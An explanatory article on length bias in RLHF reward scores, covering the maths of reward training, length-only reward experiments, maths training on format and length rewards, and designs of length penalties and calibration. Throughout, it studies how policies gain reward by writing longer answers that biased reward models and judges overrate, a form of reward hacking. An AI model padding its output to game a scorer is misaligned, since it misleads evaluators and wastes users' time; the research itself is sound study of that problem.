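# Length penalties, length normalization and post-hoc calibration of reward scores in RLHF

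## How a reward score trains a model, and how length gets into the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score each answer. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores. RLHF is now one of several stages in training chat models.

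Reward models often give longer answers higher scores whether or not the extra words help, and language models trained on those scores grow wordier. Developers have tried four corrections that don't change the reward model: subtracting a penalty for length, dividing by length, discarding overlong samples, and estimating how scores depend on length, then subtracting that estimate. Knowing how a score changes the language model's behaviour helps explain what each correction does.

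### From preferences to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. This SFT model generates two responses to a prompt x, and a person marks the better one. The two responses and the person's choice form a preference pair. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response y into one number, r(x, y).

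The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding one constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the offset of raw scores as arbitrary.

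### From a score to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy, written π, and the model it starts from is π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into text where the reward model's scores no longer match what people like.

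The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model assigns two answers the same probability, one scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other.

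Because of the exponential, a small length bias in the score can greatly change how probable an answer is. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 to the score for every token (a word or piece of a word), regardless of what the token contributes. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used β = 0.04 in training. If two answers are equally good and were equally likely before training, but one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one is exp(0.1/0.04) ≈ 12 times as probable at the optimum for that setting. Real training runs move toward this optimum without reaching it.

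Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences between responses nor the optimal policy, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The policy stays the same because the constant multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x). So a fixed penalty on how far an answer exceeds the average length for its prompt has the same optimum as the same penalty on the answer's total length.

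Rescaling the scores does affect training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every score by c at a fixed β is equivalent to dividing β by c. In the example with the 0.2 gap, doubling the scores raises the ratio from 7.4 to about 55. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore train different policies. This can confound tests of a length correction. If the correction shrinks the spread of the scores, it also acts like a larger β and keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which can shorten answers on its own. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β to 0.12 without changing the scores, average length in one of their settings was 120 tokens instead of 230.

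### The algorithms

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and compares the outcome with what another network, the value function, predicted. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than expected. PPO makes the sampled tokens more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. It stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved past a set limit in the intended direction. The KL term is usually subtracted from the reward, giving r − β log(π/π₀).

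Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and gives every token of response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO puts the KL term in the loss instead of the reward. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged, and the warning about rescaling matters less here. A length penalty does not cancel, because it lowers the scores of long responses more than those of short ones in the same group.

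Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy so that the reward becomes β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Because DPO produces no separate score to edit, a length correction has to go into the loss or the data.

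Best-of-N samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without training the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same constant to all N scores or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which response is kept. Researchers can use best-of-N to see which responses a corrected score would select before they train a policy on it.

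### What counts as length bias

Length bias is the part of a reward score that depends on a response's length and not on its quality. Length and quality are hard to separate because a fuller answer is often a better one. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A user who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" typically wants the longer, more detailed explanation, while a user who asks "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" wants a direct answer. A higher score for the longer answer may therefore be correct for the first prompt but would be bias for the second.

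Lamparth and colleagues define a feature of a response as spurious if the true reward, given the prompt and the response's other features, does not on average depend on it, and as relevant otherwise. But nobody observes the true reward, and they stress that preference data alone may not be enough to distinguish spurious features from relevant ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, since people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones and sometimes explicitly ask for detail.

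### How length gets in, and how researchers measure it

Some of the length effect comes from human raters. Lambert observes that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly, and a reward model learns the average preferences of many such raters. A simple way to check the data is to always pick the longer answer and count how often that matches the recorded preference. A match rate above 50% means the data favor longer answers.

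The other common measure is the correlation between score and length: 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It can cover all responses together or only responses to the same prompt, and the two can disagree. An early example of strong correlation across prompts appears in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which plots scores against lengths for 4,000 outputs of an SFT model. Singhal and colleagues worked within prompts, averaging the correlation over sets of eight responses, and applied both measures to three preference datasets:

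| Dataset | Source of preferences | Always picking the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Score-length correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversation) | generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Reward scores favor longer answers much more strongly than the preference data, which favor them only slightly. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected scores for each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning the reward model had learned almost nothing from them. In most pairs with wide gaps, the chosen answer was longer, and when the reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Much of what the reward model learned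 seems to have come from a small set of easy, length-driven examples.

This problem was not reliably fixed by balancing the data, which meant dropping pairs until longer answers won and lost equally often at each difference in length. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. That suggests the original WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length, although balancing also removed training data, which could have lowered accuracy too.

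The correlation between length and reward score includes both deserved credit for fuller answers and undeserved credit for length, so a high correlation doesn't by itself measure bias. Bu and colleagues tried to separate the two. They divided WebGPT pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones and trained an ordinary reward model, whose scores correlated with length at 0.51. It ranked 19% of the length-sensitive pairs wrongly and 64% of the length-neutral ones. Part of this gap comes from the sorting method, because they compared the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses rather than asking users how much detail they wanted.

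A cleaner test holds correctness fixed and varies only the length, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did with grade-school maths questions in *One Bias After Another*. For each question they prepared a concise correct answer (about 171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (about 184), and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477). An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

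All five reward models tested failed, but not all in the same direction. An older model, released in 2023, did no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones of ordinary length, but it scored padded correct answers above incorrect ones at a high rate. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. One of these newer models still had a correlation of 0.27 between score and length on a general benchmark. Judged by that correlation alone, it would seem to need a length penalty, but a penalty would have worsened its tendency to underrate long correct answers.

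Papers also measure length in different units. Many researchers count tokens, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, so a penalty per unit of length does not carry over directly from one paper to another.

Researchers usually judge the trained policy by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, often another language model, prefers its answer to a baseline's. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) warns that these judges can have the same length bias as the reward model, so a policy that has only learned to write longer answers can score well with both. Singhal and colleagues found that training on a reward computed from length alone reproduced most of the gains that judges measured. A length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the difference in length between the two answers. Lambert reports that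 the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench both adopted linear corrections of this kind after length bias became common.

### Where the four corrections act

A length penalty changes the reward score used in training. *ODIN* tested a penalty that replaces the reward score r with r − αL, where L is the response's length in tokens and the penalty coefficient α is the reward lost per token.

In its simplest form, length normalization replaces the reward score r with r/L, where L is the length of the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this among the standard remedies, though the term also covers dividing a log-probability or a training loss by length. A reward score's zero point is arbitrary, but it matters when scores are divided by length, because adding the same constant to every score beforehand can change which of two answers scores higher.

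Discarding overlong samples changes which responses the model is trained on without changing any scores. Any response longer than a set limit is left out of the update.

Post-hoc calibration fits a curve of score against length, f(L), to a batch of responses that the reward model has already scored. It then replaces each score r with r − γf(L) for training or selection, where the calibration strength γ sets how much of the fitted trend to remove. The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) requires only that batch and doesn't change the preference data, the reward model's training or the reinforcement learning procedure.

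## What a reward that measures only length can achieve

If reward scores depend heavily on length, some of the improvement credited to RLHF may come from answers getting longer. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model in PPO with a reward based only on length. The resulting policies beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained on a reward model did.

### The length-only experiment

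The policies and reward models were all built on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the datasets were WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. The length-only runs replaced the learned score with

r = 1 − |L/target − 1|.

This reward is 0 for an empty response, rises linearly to 1 at the target length, and falls at the same rate beyond it. It does not depend on the prompt or the wording of the response. Singhal and colleagues set the targets by hand, at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, so that answers could grow without becoming too long.

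Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

| Source of answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Normal PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
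| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO without the KL term | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Length-only PPO gained 6 points on WebGPT, compared with 8 for normal PPO, and scored one point higher than normal PPO on the other two datasets. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The learned reward could also have a modest real advantage that is too small to detect with this many prompts. Comparing the two policies head to head would have been a more direct test than comparing each with the SFT model.

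### Was it only the judge?

The obvious explanation is that the judges like long answers. The last two rows of the table are controls for this.

Picking the longest of eight SFT samples lengthens answers without any training. On WebGPT, the longest samples averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for length-only PPO, but won only 48% of comparisons. On RLCD, they were also longer than the length-only policy's answers, but their win rate was 52%, compared with 64% for the policy. If the judges had considered only length, they would have favored the longest samples.

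Removing the KL term had a similar effect. Answers got much longer on WebGPT and RLCD, and the gain over the SFT model shrank by about half on WebGPT and mostly or entirely disappeared on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL term matters because it penalizes repetitive, rambling text, which is unlikely under the SFT model, so a policy that has to get longer while staying close to that model may add description instead.

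On two of the three datasets, these controls rule out judges who only count words, but they don't rule out a partial preference for length. The longest of eight samples is often the one where the model rambled, while training can lengthen answers in general, so judges who like length but dislike rambling would produce the same pattern. On the third dataset, Stack, all four methods land between 57% and 59%, so a preference for length could explain the whole result.

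### How much of the reward gain came from length

A second analysis needs no judge. PPO raised the reward score on all three datasets, and Singhal and colleagues checked whether its answers also scored higher than SFT answers of the same length. They sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the change in average score within each bucket, and averaged those changes, weighting each bucket by its number of answers:

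non-length reward gain = Σ_b (n_b/n) · (average r after PPO in bucket b − average r before PPO in bucket b).

Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b, including those from both before and after PPO, and n is the total across all buckets. Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1, and PPO raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the non-length gain is zero because answers of the same length score the same before and after PPO.

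| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is not very reliable, because normal PPO more than doubled the average length there and few buckets held many answers from both models. The runs with a higher KL coefficient kept lengths closer together, which makes the comparison fairer. In those runs, the non-length share on WebGPT was 15%, but the total gain was much smaller (0.20).

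Stack has the opposite problem. Its SFT answers already averaged 203 tokens and the limit was 256, so PPO could gain little by lengthening them. That limit may partly explain Stack's higher non-length share.

This measure counts everything an answer gains by moving into a bucket of longer answers as an effect of length. Like the correlation between score and length, it therefore can't separate length bias from deserved credit for fuller answers.

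The non-length share was lowest on WebGPT, where the reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length within a prompt, and highest on Stack, where the correlation was weakest. Three datasets can't establish a trend, but a fourth reward model gives better evidence about why PPO lengthened answers. Singhal and colleagues trained it on comparisons of answers' harmlessness, and its correlation with length was about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often the harmless option. PPO against this model did not make answers longer, so the growth on the other datasets depended on what their reward models scored highly.

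Outputs can also get longer without a separate reward model. DPO raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### From these results to a claim about RLHF

The experiment does not show that RLHF mostly teaches models to write more. The judges are one reason, and there are a few others.

The length-only reward peaks at a target length that someone chose, so it contains some human knowledge about how long a good answer should be. This matters less than it seems to on WebGPT and Stack, because PPO training capped responses at or just above the target. On WebGPT both were 156 tokens, so the reward never fell with length and was simply L/156. On Stack the target was 250 and the cap 256. Only on RLCD, with a target of 120 and a cap of 156, could an answer lose much reward by being too long. The caps still kept answers from growing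 indefinitely in training.

Longer answers may also be better answers. In one of the paper's sample outputs, for a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate, the SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After normal PPO, the model correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent several sentences on the other options. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO model wrote a long paragraph that concluded the reason was mostly "choice and comfort". Both answers got longer, but only the first clearly improved. The experiment doesn't show how common each case is, because it had no human raters and no measure of correctness.

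The WebGPT reward model was only 61.5% accurate, so it was easy for a length-only reward to match. Using a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy only slightly, which suggests that size wasn't the main problem but doesn't show what better preference data would do.

Crude rewards can match learned ones in other settings too. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used GRPO to train models on BLEU, a score for how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These models were competitive with models trained on a reward model across four instruction-following benchmarks, and human evaluators rated their outputs about equally good. But a good reference answer gives the policy much more information about content than a length target does.

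### Do newer reward models still work this way?

The length-only experiment doesn't appear to have been repeated against a reward model from 2025 or 2026. Later work does offer measurements of newer reward models and training runs that use them.

Scores from recent reward models correlate much less with length. Fein and colleagues scored 64 candidate answers to each of 512 general instructions. For four recent reward models, the average within-prompt correlation between score and length ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 study. Some of that drop probably comes from the test itself, since a reward model from 2023 reached only 0.17 on the same prompts. The gap between old and new was clearer on grade-school maths questions, where the correlation was 0.30 for the older model and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the recent ones.

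*PIKA* (2025), which builds synthetic training data, found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across all responses to 5,000 prompts. With five candidates per prompt, the reward model's top choice was the longest one 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The reward model does favor longer responses, but a policy that learned only to write more would miss most of what it rewards.

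Training can still make answers much longer, but large gains in judged scores no longer require it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO on the model Qwen3-8B doubled the average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while length stayed almost flat, at 1,178 tokens.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an even clearer counterexample. GRPO against a reward model from the Skywork family cut a 4-billion-parameter model's average answer length by 44%. The model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval still rose from 69.4% to 72.2%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 59.4% to 77.1%. A reward for longer answers could not have produced this result, but a reward for shorter ones might have produced some of the gain, because the starting model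 was very wordy. A length-only run with a low target would be the natural control.

An increase in response length during training isn't always evidence of a length-biased reward model, either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an RLHF run in which responses quickly got longer, mostly because the model wrote more reasoning before its answer. The reward model scored only the final answer, so it could not have been scoring the extra reasoning directly.

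### Format and length in mathematics

Maths problems have answers that a program can check, which removes the worry about judges' tastes. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on maths problems with GRPO without using the correct answers. Their reward had two parts. The format part was 1 if the response put its final answer in a box and the contents were valid mathematical notation, whether or not the answer was right, and 0 otherwise. The length part depended on u = L/L_max, the response's length as a fraction of the maximum:

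- 1 − (1 − 2u)² when u is at most 0.5
- 1 − 2(2u − 1)² when u is above 0.5

This curve rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response with valid formatting received the sum of both parts, and one without it could receive at most 0. For comparison, Xin and colleagues trained the same models on an ordinary verifiable reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

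The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks. The last column shows the gain from format and length divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length | Share of normal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 103% |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 123% |
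| Qwen-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Llama3.1-8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 105% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral version) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 88% |

The paper instead divides the final scores, which gives 92% to 107%. This overstates the method's effect, because the final scores include what the model could already do before training. By that measure, the 72B model would get 87% with no training.

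Most of the recovered gain came from format. In the 7B runs, about 85% of the improvement came in roughly the first 15 training steps, while the model was learning to format its answers correctly. Adding the length term to the format reward raised scores by 0.1 to 5.3 points, depending on the model.

The larger length effects are open to some doubt. Xin and colleagues also tried a length reward made of two straight lines, with the same peak and the same values at both ends. The 7B model averaged 51.0 with this reward, slightly below the 51.6 it reached when rewarded for format alone. They take this as a sign that the exact curve doesn't matter, but it could equally mean that the original curve's 56.8 was partly luck. One of the three benchmarks has only 30 problems, and two extra correct answers there account for more than half of the length reward's lead over the correctness reward on the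 7B model.

The position of the peak did matter at the extremes. With the peak at a tenth of the maximum length, responses kept shrinking and accuracy declined after an early jump. Another run combined the ordinary correctness reward with a length reward that rose all the way to the length limit. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were hitting the limit and getting cut off, and accuracy fell badly. A length reward needs a sensible target or some other constraint, as the chat experiment without a KL term also suggests.

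A model can get better at maths without being told which answers are right. Xin and colleagues' explanation is that it could already solve most of the problems, but not reliably on the first try. Given 64 attempts per problem, the 7B model found a correct answer to 94.0% of the problems in one benchmark before training, and 94.4% after training with either reward. The researchers expect the method to do little for a model that lacks the underlying ability.

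The Qwen results need extra caution, because Qwen models can improve on rewards that contain no useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The review does not settle the cause. One possibility is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of MATH-500, while a Llama model could do so for under 4%. Another possibility is that PPO-style clipping, which limits how far each token's probability can move, reinforces habits the model already has. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same difference between model families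 when incorrect answers are rewarded, and attributes it to contamination.

Xin and colleagues checked both possibilities. Without clipping, the 7B model still averaged 55.0. On three benchmarks they consider uncontaminated, its average rose from 5.2 to 18.8 with the format and length reward, compared with 16.3 with the correctness reward and 14.6 with format alone. The gains from random rewards had largely vanished on problems from 2025, so this result is hard to attribute to memorized answers. The Llama and Mistral results are probably the best evidence that length itself contributed, since Llama models have shown little response to random rewards. Adding the length term to the format reward raised their scores by 5.3 and 4.1 points.

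## Subtracting a fixed penalty for each token

The length rewards in the last section pulled answers toward a target. A length penalty only pushes answers to be shorter. The additive form replaces the reward score r with

r − αL.

This method subtracts a fixed amount α from a response's reward for every token or character, whether it is part of the answer or padding. In 2024, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* described this as a broadly adopted remedy for length bias.

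### What the penalty does to the optimal policy

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalized score into the standard RLHF objective and solved for the optimum:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − αL)/β) / Z(x).

The new part is the factor exp(−αL/β). Each extra token multiplies a response's probability, relative to other responses to the same prompt, by exp(−α/β), so the same α has a stronger effect when β is smaller. With α = 0.001 per token and β = 0.04, the factor is 0.975 per token, or 0.08 over 100 tokens. With β = 0.12, it is 0.43 over 100 tokens.

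The α that would remove a bias does not depend on β, though. If the score contains a bias of b per token, each extra token multiplies the probability by exp((b − α)/β), which is 1 whenever α = b. A smaller β magnifies the effect of any error in α. Suppose α is 0.0005 too high and two equally good answers differ by 200 tokens. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the shorter answer over the longer one by 12 when β is 0.04, but only by 2.3 when β is 0.12.

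The penalty also shortens answers to some prompts much more than others. If the lengths of unpenalized answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the penalty lowers the average length by (α/β)s². With α = 0.001 and β = 0.04, answers become 10 tokens shorter on average when s is 20 tokens, and 90 tokens shorter when s is 60. Real lengths aren't exactly normal, but answers to open-ended prompts should still shrink the most because their lengths vary more.

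### When shorter means worse

Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus a bias of b per token, and training subtracts a penalty of α per token. Ignoring the KL term, the policy can then raise its reward by adding tokens until the next one would add less than α − b to quality. If α equals b, the policy stops when extra tokens no longer improve quality, but if α is larger, it leaves out useful content.

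With a verifiable reward, b is usually close to zero, so any positive α can lower accuracy somewhat. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that when reasoning models are trained with a fixed penalty, the penalized reward is highest at the length where one more token adds α to accuracy, and accuracy is still rising at that point. For example, if accuracy at length L is 0.8(1 − e^(−L/1000)), it approaches 80% as reasoning gets longer. With α = 0.0001 per token, the penalized reward is highest at about 2,080 tokens, where accuracy is 70%.

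The paper proposes starting with a negative α, which rewards longer reasoning, and raising it above zero later in training. This may help the model learn to solve problems before its answers get shorter. But if the final α and the relationship between accuracy and length are the same as they would be without this schedule, the best final length is also the same.

### One pair of answers

*RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open training recipe, used α = 0.001 per character, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* adopted the same value. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.004 per token.

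If two equally good answers have the same reward score but one is 600 characters (about 100 words) longer, the penalty lowers the longer answer's score by an extra 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its chance of being preferred falls from 50% to σ(−0.6), or about 35%. If the longer answer had originally scored 1 point higher, its chance would fall from 73% to 60%. It needs an original lead of more than 0.6 to remain more likely to be preferred.

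The effect on a trained policy can be far larger. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.6 makes the longer answer about 1/400 (e⁻⁶) as probable at the optimum. The effect also depends on the reward model's scale, because 0.6 matters less when scores typically differ by 5 than when they differ by 1.

### What the penalty does during training

*DLER* (2025) notes that work on shortening models' reasoning commonly uses GRPO with a correctness reward plus a length term. This combination can make even a tiny penalty powerful. If every response in a group is correct, only the penalty separates them. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is then proportional to α, so α cancels when GRPO divides by it:

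Aᵢ = (mean length − Lᵢ) / standard deviation of length.

In principle, a penalty of 0.00001 per token produces the same advantages for that group as one of 0.001. Reward model scores rarely tie exactly, so this matters mainly for verifiable rewards.

Another difficulty is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish a useful step from a digression. *Length Value Model* (2026) argues that a penalty applied at the end of a response is a poor training signal because it doesn't identify which earlier tokens made the response long. Its method instead estimates how each token affects the remaining length, so the policy gets feedback immediately. One version adds a length term to the advantage, which changes what the policy optimizes. Another only gives earlier feedback and leaves the optimum unchanged, so it can't replace a penalty meant to make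 the best answer shorter.

### Other shapes

The plain penalty charges the same amount for the tenth token and the thousandth. Other designs vary the charge:

| Shape | Reward lost for one more unit of length |
|---|---|
| Plain penalty | α at every length |
| Scaled by the spread of rewards | σ/N at every length, changing as σ changes |
| Threshold with a cap | nothing, then a constant amount, then nothing again |
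| Tolerance band | a gain below the band, nothing inside it, a loss above it |
| Cosine curve | almost nothing at both ends, most in the middle |

Singhal and colleagues scaled the penalty by the spread of rewards, replacing r with r + (1 − L/N)σ. N is a maximum length, and σ without parentheses is a moving average of the standard deviation of reward scores. The expression expands to r + σ − (σ/N)L. The added σ is the same for every response, so this is equivalent to an ordinary penalty with α = σ/N. If σ is 1 and N is 200, each token lowers the reward by 0.005. The penalty adjusts automatically to reward models with different scales.

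This penalty may still be the wrong size. *ODIN* points out that removing the correlation between score and length requires knowing how the two vary together, which keeps changing during training. The α that removes the correlation is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length. If the correlation is 0.5 and lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, α is 0.01σ per token, twice the penalty that N = 200 gives. *ODIN* therefore used a tunable constant α, although a constant doesn't follow those changes either. The penalty improved the trade-off between judged score and length, but less than training a reward model to separate length from quality did.

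In Singhal and colleagues' 2023 version, reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, average length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the penalized policy to normal PPO in only 44% of comparisons. Training had similar convergence failures when the penalty started only past a length threshold.

A penalty can also be normalized by the length limit alone. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts a coefficient times L/L_max, where L is the response length and L_max is the maximum response length. The penalty per token is the coefficient divided by L_max, so doubling the limit without changing the coefficient halves it.

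**Threshold with a cap.** *Read Before You Use* (2026) trains a vision-language model on a correctness score between 0 and 1 from an AI judge, minus a length penalty. The penalty is zero up to twice the reference answer's length, then rises linearly to 0.5 at four times the reference length and stays there. For a 50-word reference, each word from the 101st to the 200th lowers the reward by 0.005. Because of the cap, a fully correct answer of any length scores higher than a completely wrong one. But words past four times the reference length add no further penalty. If every answer in a GRPO group is that long, they all lose 0.5 and the penalty has no effect.

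A threshold also leaves any length bias below it uncorrected, so a policy trained on a biased score can still gain by padding answers up to the threshold.

**Tolerance band.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained models to imitate particular people in chats and on Reddit. A reply could be too short as well as too long, so they compared its length with that of the person's real reply. On Reddit, replies between 0.8 and 1.1 times the real length lost nothing. Outside that band, the penalty was

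- 0.45 · (0.8 − ratio)/0.8 for short replies
- 0.15 · (ratio − 1.1)/1.1 for long replies

up to a maximum of 0.25. If the real reply has 100 tokens, a 40-token imitation loses 0.225 and a 160-token one loses 0.068. For chat, the band was wider, from 0.6 to 1.4, but the penalty again rose more steeply for short replies. This protects against terseness, which a plain penalty encourages, but it requires a reference length.

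*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also uses a two-sided term, after early trials produced summaries up to five times the target length. It adds a reward of exp(−|target − L|/target), which any deviation from the target lowers. A 10% miss lowers the reward by about 0.1, but the reward changes little far from the target. Cutting a summary from five times the target length to four raises it by only 0.03.

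**Cosine curve.** A penalty can follow half a cosine wave, for example λ(1 − cos πu)/2, where u runs from 0 to 1 across the penalized range and λ is the largest total deduction. The deduction for each additional token starts at zero, peaks halfway through the range and returns to zero, so the penalty begins gradually.

### Putting the penalty into DPO

To put the penalty into DPO's loss, Park and colleagues rearranged the penalized optimum to express the reward in terms of the policy:

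r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + αL + β log Z(x).

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z(x) term cancels, as in ordinary DPO. For a chosen answer y₊ of length L₊ and a rejected answer y₋ of length L₋, the loss becomes −log σ(m), where

m = β log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) + α(L₊ − L₋).

The last term is a margin proportional to the difference in length. Training still makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the strength of the update is proportional to σ(−m). If the chosen answer is longer, m is larger and the update is weaker, so the policy learns less from preferences that length could explain. With α = 0.01 and a difference of 50 tokens, the first update has a weight of 0.38 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

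Park and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with two datasets. Chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, compared with 38 and 35 in the summarization data. Despite these small gaps, ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average.

With the margin, answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. At the same β, GPT-4's preference for them rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summarization, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer at equal length. Ordinary DPO kept answers short at β = 0.5, but this also kept the policy close to the SFT model. Runs with a margin and a lower β matched that length, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarization. These runs also moved farther from the SFT model, so the margin let the policy change in other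 ways without making its answers longer. Each result is based on 256 sampled answers.

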